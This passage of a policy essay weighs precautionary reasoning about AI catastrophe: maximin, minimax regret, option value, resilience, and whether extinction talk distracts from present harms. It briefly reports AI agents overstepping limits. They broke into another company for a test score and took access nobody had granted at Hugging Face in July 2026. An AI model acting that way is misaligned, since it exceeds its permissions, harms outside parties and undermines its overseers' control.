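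David Resnik's version is somewhere in between. It calls for reasonable measures against threats that are plausible and serious. A threat is plausible if there are scientific arguments for it, such as a good analogy or a fit with what we already know. AI systems permanently escaping human control seems plausible in this sense, given that agents have already broken into another company for the sake of a test score. The choice of remedy then depends mostly on what counts as reasonable.

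The legal scholar Cass Sunstein objects that strong versions of the precautionary principle can forbid every option, including the precaution. Winter and Bullock argue that strict rules made nuclear reactors too expensive, and that air pollution from other fuels probably killed hundreds of thousands of people as a result. Someone who applied the Wingspread statement to both the reactors and the rules would reject both. A ban on advanced AI has the same problem if it might leave people without a defence against the next pandemic.

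Weak versions avoid this because they rule out only one excuse for inaction. For the same reason, a government can't use them to choose between two dangerous options. The European Union's version adds an analysis of the costs of acting and not acting, which makes it workable but hard to distinguish from expected-value reasoning.

Another approach, recommended by the philosopher Hans Jonas, is to give pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. Critics point out that anyone who did so for long would end up with false beliefs. It is better to estimate the danger as honestly as possible and then require a lower probability before acting when the stakes are higher.

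### Preparing for the worst case

Maximin is a rule for people who don't trust any of the probabilities. It means choosing the option whose worst outcome is the least bad. It is far too cautious for general use. If one option yields 7 or 6 and another yields 15 or 5, maximin selects the first, even when the 15 is 99% likely.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, defends maximin only when four conditions hold:

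- We cannot know the probabilities, or can estimate them only very insecurely.
- We care relatively little about gains above the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The outcomes we consider are realistic.

For AI, the conditions about probabilities and unacceptable outcomes seem fairly well met. Whether the condition about gains is met depends on the policy. A few months' delay gives up little, but a permanent ban might give up cures that many people care about very much. A ban also wouldn't guarantee an acceptable minimum, since people without advanced AI would still face nuclear war and pandemics.

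Requiring outcomes to be realistic matters even more than it seems to. Here are the earlier figures with one addition, a possible disaster that only faster AI progress would prevent.

| | AI catastrophe that a delay would prevent | Other catastrophe that faster AI would prevent | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | −1 | −10,001 | −1 |
| No delay | −10,000 | 0 | 0 |

Without the middle column, the worst result of delaying is −1 and maximin clearly favours the delay. Adding that column lowers the worst result of delaying to −10,001, so maximin favours going ahead by one unit. The probability of the added disaster makes no difference, so a debater can reverse the recommendation by inventing a disaster. Anyone who uses maximin to argue for a pause has to explain why disasters caused by AI are realistic and disasters AI would have prevented are not.

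A related rule, minimax regret, gives more weight to missed benefits. Regret is the difference between the result we get and the best we could have got in the same circumstances, and we choose the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. The rule's recommendation flips in the same way in this table, but the two rules can disagree. Sven Ove Hansson gives the example of a dying lake that a chemical might save, though it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Under maximin we leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome is that we add the chemical, harm the animals and lose the lake anyway. Under minimax regret we add the chemical, because we would regret failing to save the lake more than treating it in vain. An AI safety measure that might not work presents a similar choice.

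### One decision or many

The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh, commenting on the survival stories of Cappelen and colleagues, argues that what the precautionary principle recommends depends on whether we apply it to the decision to risk human extinction or to the decision to release a model slightly better than the last one. Companies usually make the second kind of decision.

Suppose each new model adds a 0.01% chance of catastrophe, and a government takes precautions only when a decision carries a risk of at least 1%. It would allow every model, and after a thousand models the combined risk would be about 9.5%. The principle does not specify whether to judge each release separately or the whole series together. Vredenburgh thinks judging a release separately would probably even require going ahead with it, since its benefits are large and its added risk is tiny. Given how governments have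 handled climate change, she doubts they will judge the series as a whole.

Governments sometimes set limits on a total, such as a worker's yearly dose of radiation. A similar limit for AI would deal with Vredenburgh's problem in principle, but nobody can measure how much one model adds to the risk of extinction the way an inspector can measure radiation. A cruder solution is to review the whole industry's direction every year or so, instead of looking only at the latest product.

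Cappelen and colleagues think an accident is more likely than careful reflection to lead to a ban. Vredenburgh agrees but sees a moral problem with regulators relying on this. An official who kept safety rules weak in the hope of a useful accident would be using the victims merely as a means. The accident would also have to be bad enough to change policy without being the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent.

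### Big bang, low bar

Price thinks people need a slogan for the idea that the worse a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be before we take it seriously, and he suggests "big bang, low bar". Emergency rooms already work this way. They admit many people who turn out not to be having a heart attack so that they miss very few who are. Criminal courts instead require strong evidence before they convict, because convicting an innocent person is so bad. In both cases the burden of proof depends on which mistake is worse.

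He suggests commercial aviation as a benchmark for AI. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly one in ten million per flight, which he offers as a very crude upper limit on acceptable risk for a technology that might threaten the species. The comparison is incomplete because he doesn't say whether a flight corresponds to a model, a year or the whole future of AI. But even the superforecasters' estimate for this century is about 38,000 times his limit, so choosing a different unit probably wouldn't bring the estimate within it.

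Price has a good case that public figures should not dismiss the danger. However, the low bar is a much better guide to what deserves attention than to what to do next, because many other possible disasters also meet it, including some that a badly designed AI policy might cause.

### From "no one can know" to "carry on"

The economist Tyler Cowen starts from the same uncertainty and reaches nearly the opposite conclusion. In Marginal Revolution's *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), he points out that nobody foresaw what the printing press or fossil fuels would lead to. He thinks people who argue at length about AI catastrophe come to overestimate how predictable the future is, and drift towards pessimism because destruction is easier to describe than a complicated future that works. He favors "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario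 as unlikely. He argues that Americans' long period of stability is ending anyway, so "we should take the plunge" and get something in return.

Scott Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to reason that we have no idea what will happen, and therefore it will be fine. He imagines an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. We would be radically uncertain about it, and nobody would find that comforting. He then tries out three ways of rescuing Cowen's argument:

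- **New technologies have not killed humanity before.** One could equally say that more intelligent species tend to replace less intelligent ones, and uncertainty doesn't tell us which comparison to use.
- **Extinction is only one of many possible futures.** The scenarios need not be equally likely, and anyone can shrink the share that end badly by inventing more harmless ones.
- **Nobody has proved that AI is dangerous.** Early in 2020, people said that there was no evidence the new coronavirus spread between humans, when nobody had yet done the studies.

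These replies work, but Alexander then makes the same mistake of counting possibilities that he criticizes in Cowen. He says that total uncertainty about a statement means giving it a probability of 50%. We can't give 50% each to "AI will cause extinction", "AI will cause a golden age" and "AI will change little", since only one of them can happen.

The label is also a little unfair, because Cowen doesn't say that everything will be fine. He expects a lot of disruption, and he has funded some work on alignment. His best point is that refusing AI would not keep the world as it was, and Alexander does not address it. We have to compare one uncertain future with another, so a decision table should include disasters in the "delay" row as well as the "no delay" row.

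Even so, that doesn't justify taking the plunge, as Cowen wants. The end of stability doesn't make every speed and safeguard equally good, and waiting 90 days before using a new model is still an option. He also makes forecasts, such as that the good will considerably outweigh the bad and that international cooperation is not available. If nobody can foresee the effects of AI, he can't foresee those either. Radical agnosticism therefore undermines his optimism about as much as it undermines confident predictions of doom.

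### When waiting is worth it

Keeping an option open is worth something if we might later learn that we want to use it. Economists call this option value. The value of information is how much better we expect to do by learning something before we choose, so a study that could not change anyone's decision has no such value.

Suppose a government is considering a safety rule that would cost an unrecoverable 30 units. Without the rule, a new AI system is equally likely to be harmless or to do 100 units of damage, and everyone will know which after a year. In one case, the damage comes at 10 units a year for ten years. In the other, all of it comes in the first year and can't be undone.

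| Policy | Expected cost if damage is gradual | Expected cost if damage is immediate and irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt the rule now | 30 | 30 |
| Never adopt it | 50 | 50 |
| Wait a year, then decide | 20 | 50 |

Waiting is right when the damage is gradual, because half the time the government learns that it doesn't need the rule, and the other half it suffers 10 units of damage and then pays 30 for the rule. When the damage is immediate, the government learns too late to prevent it. The probabilities, the total damage and the cost of the rule are the same in both cases. If a harmful system could cause either kind of damage, waiting is still better if the chance that its damage would be immediate is less than one in three.

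Many ordinary AI harms, such as bad refunds from a customer-service agent, resemble the gradual version, while an irreversible loss of control resembles the immediate one. Publishing a model's weights is also irreversible.

Precautions can also be hard to reverse. Winter and Bullock warn that regulations tend to persist after the reasons for them have gone, and give the example of a 1992 American law on home taping that personal computers soon made mostly obsolete. The scientists at Asilomar reduced this problem by choosing protections they could relax as evidence arrived, and an expiry date could do the same for an AI law.

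Winter and Bullock propose that governments avoid heavy regulation for now while building up their ability to regulate. Hiring experts, setting up secure testing and writing flexible legal powers take years, so a government that waits until the danger is unmistakable will probably start too late. This approach deals well with the delay in making policy, but even a well-staffed agency could argue about the evidence until the damage was done. The proposal would be stronger if governments named in advance the findings that would lead them to act.

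### Resilience

Narayanan and Kapoor would rather not base policy on the probability of catastrophe. They think the two camps see AI so differently that experts are unlikely to reach a consensus, and that a compromise between them can fail. Keeping powerful models in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would also concentrate power and create single points of failure. Spreading models widely would reduce those two risks but might make a superintelligence harder to contain.

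Their alternative is resilience, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. They favour measures that would help whatever happens with AI, such as early warning systems, incident reporting, protection for whistleblowers and better defences for software. They would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials to guard against AI-assisted biological attacks, which would also help against attackers who never use AI. The idea is attractive because a legislator who puts the risk of extinction at 10% and one who puts it at zero could vote for the same bill.

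In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan call for stronger justification for AI controls that restrict people because of anticipated harm, burden companies for what other people do with their products, or bypass normal lawmaking. They point out that people defended the early internet against computer worms with better software, faster patches and rewards for finding bugs, without restricting access to computers. They admit that the transition was painful and that governments have so far done too little to build resilience against AI.

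That last admission is a practical weakness, since an unfunded policy protects no one. The deeper problem is that resilience only works if society survives the shock and can recover. Stronger hospitals and better backups would help after a terrible cyberattack, and they might also stop an AI system from gaining control. But if people permanently lost control, recovery would be impossible.

The events of July 2026 also count against part of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasoning. They had argued that a system would have to prove itself in minor tasks before anyone gave it access to anything important, and that people would shut it down and redesign it if it misbehaved. OpenAI's agents took access nobody had given them, and the company was slow to notice. Rules about how customers use AI would not have applied to OpenAI's internal test. But Hugging Face's own defenders shut the agents out, which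 is the kind of protection Narayanan and Kapoor recommend.

One group of their measures also fits less well with the others. They concede that these measures, which include releasing open models and having several regulators instead of one, might make a superintelligence harder to control. They recommend them cautiously and are ready to change course. A government could adopt the rest of their measures without resolving whether these ones would make control harder.

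### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Narayanan had defended different priorities in 2023 with Seth Lazar and Jeremy Howard, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* They argued that people misusing AI would cause serious harm long before a rogue system could, and that a society unable to handle today's risks had little hope of handling later ones. They also suspected that the regulations that industry leaders wanted would increase those leaders' power. But they still supported the precautionary principle and institutions that could respond to new dangers.

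Brookings made a similar case in July 2025, welcoming the turn away from existential risk at that year's Paris AI summit because researchers had limited resources. Its argument relied on the claim that AI agents were nowhere near doing AI research even at the level of an ordinary technician. That was a reasonable basis for putting urgent problems first, but it is harder to defend now that the time horizons METR measures have grown so much. Present harms may still deserve most of the money, but that argument can no longer depend on existential risk being remote.

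Whether attention to extinction distracts from other harms is a separate question from whether extinction deserves less attention. The first question is about cause and effect, and researchers have tested part of it. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI as an existential threat, some read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. All participants then rated how likely and how serious various outcomes were.

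The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, but there was no consistent sign that they worried less about bias, misinformation or lost jobs. All groups remained more concerned about immediate harms than existential ones when they judged what AI was likely to do. In the second experiment, however, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference just short of significance after correction for multiple tests. In the third and largest experiment, those who had read them rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that chance could explain.

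This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not push other worries out of people's minds. It is weaker evidence about governments and charities, because money they spend on one problem can't be spent on another. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and treats the effects on funding, expertise and regulators' attention as open questions. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI have made documented harms less visible.

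*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into steps and finds gaps in several of them. For example, critics say that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused the investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. Even if the talk did increase investment, critics would still have to show that this reduced the effort spent on present harms.

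Bengio finds it odd to ask people to stop discussing one danger for the sake of another, as if they had to stop talking about climate change to discuss child labour. He thinks people concerned about different AI dangers should be allies, because they all want public oversight of AI. They do agree on measures such as incident reporting and outside audits, but less so on open-weight models, which some value as a check on the power of large companies and others want to restrict.
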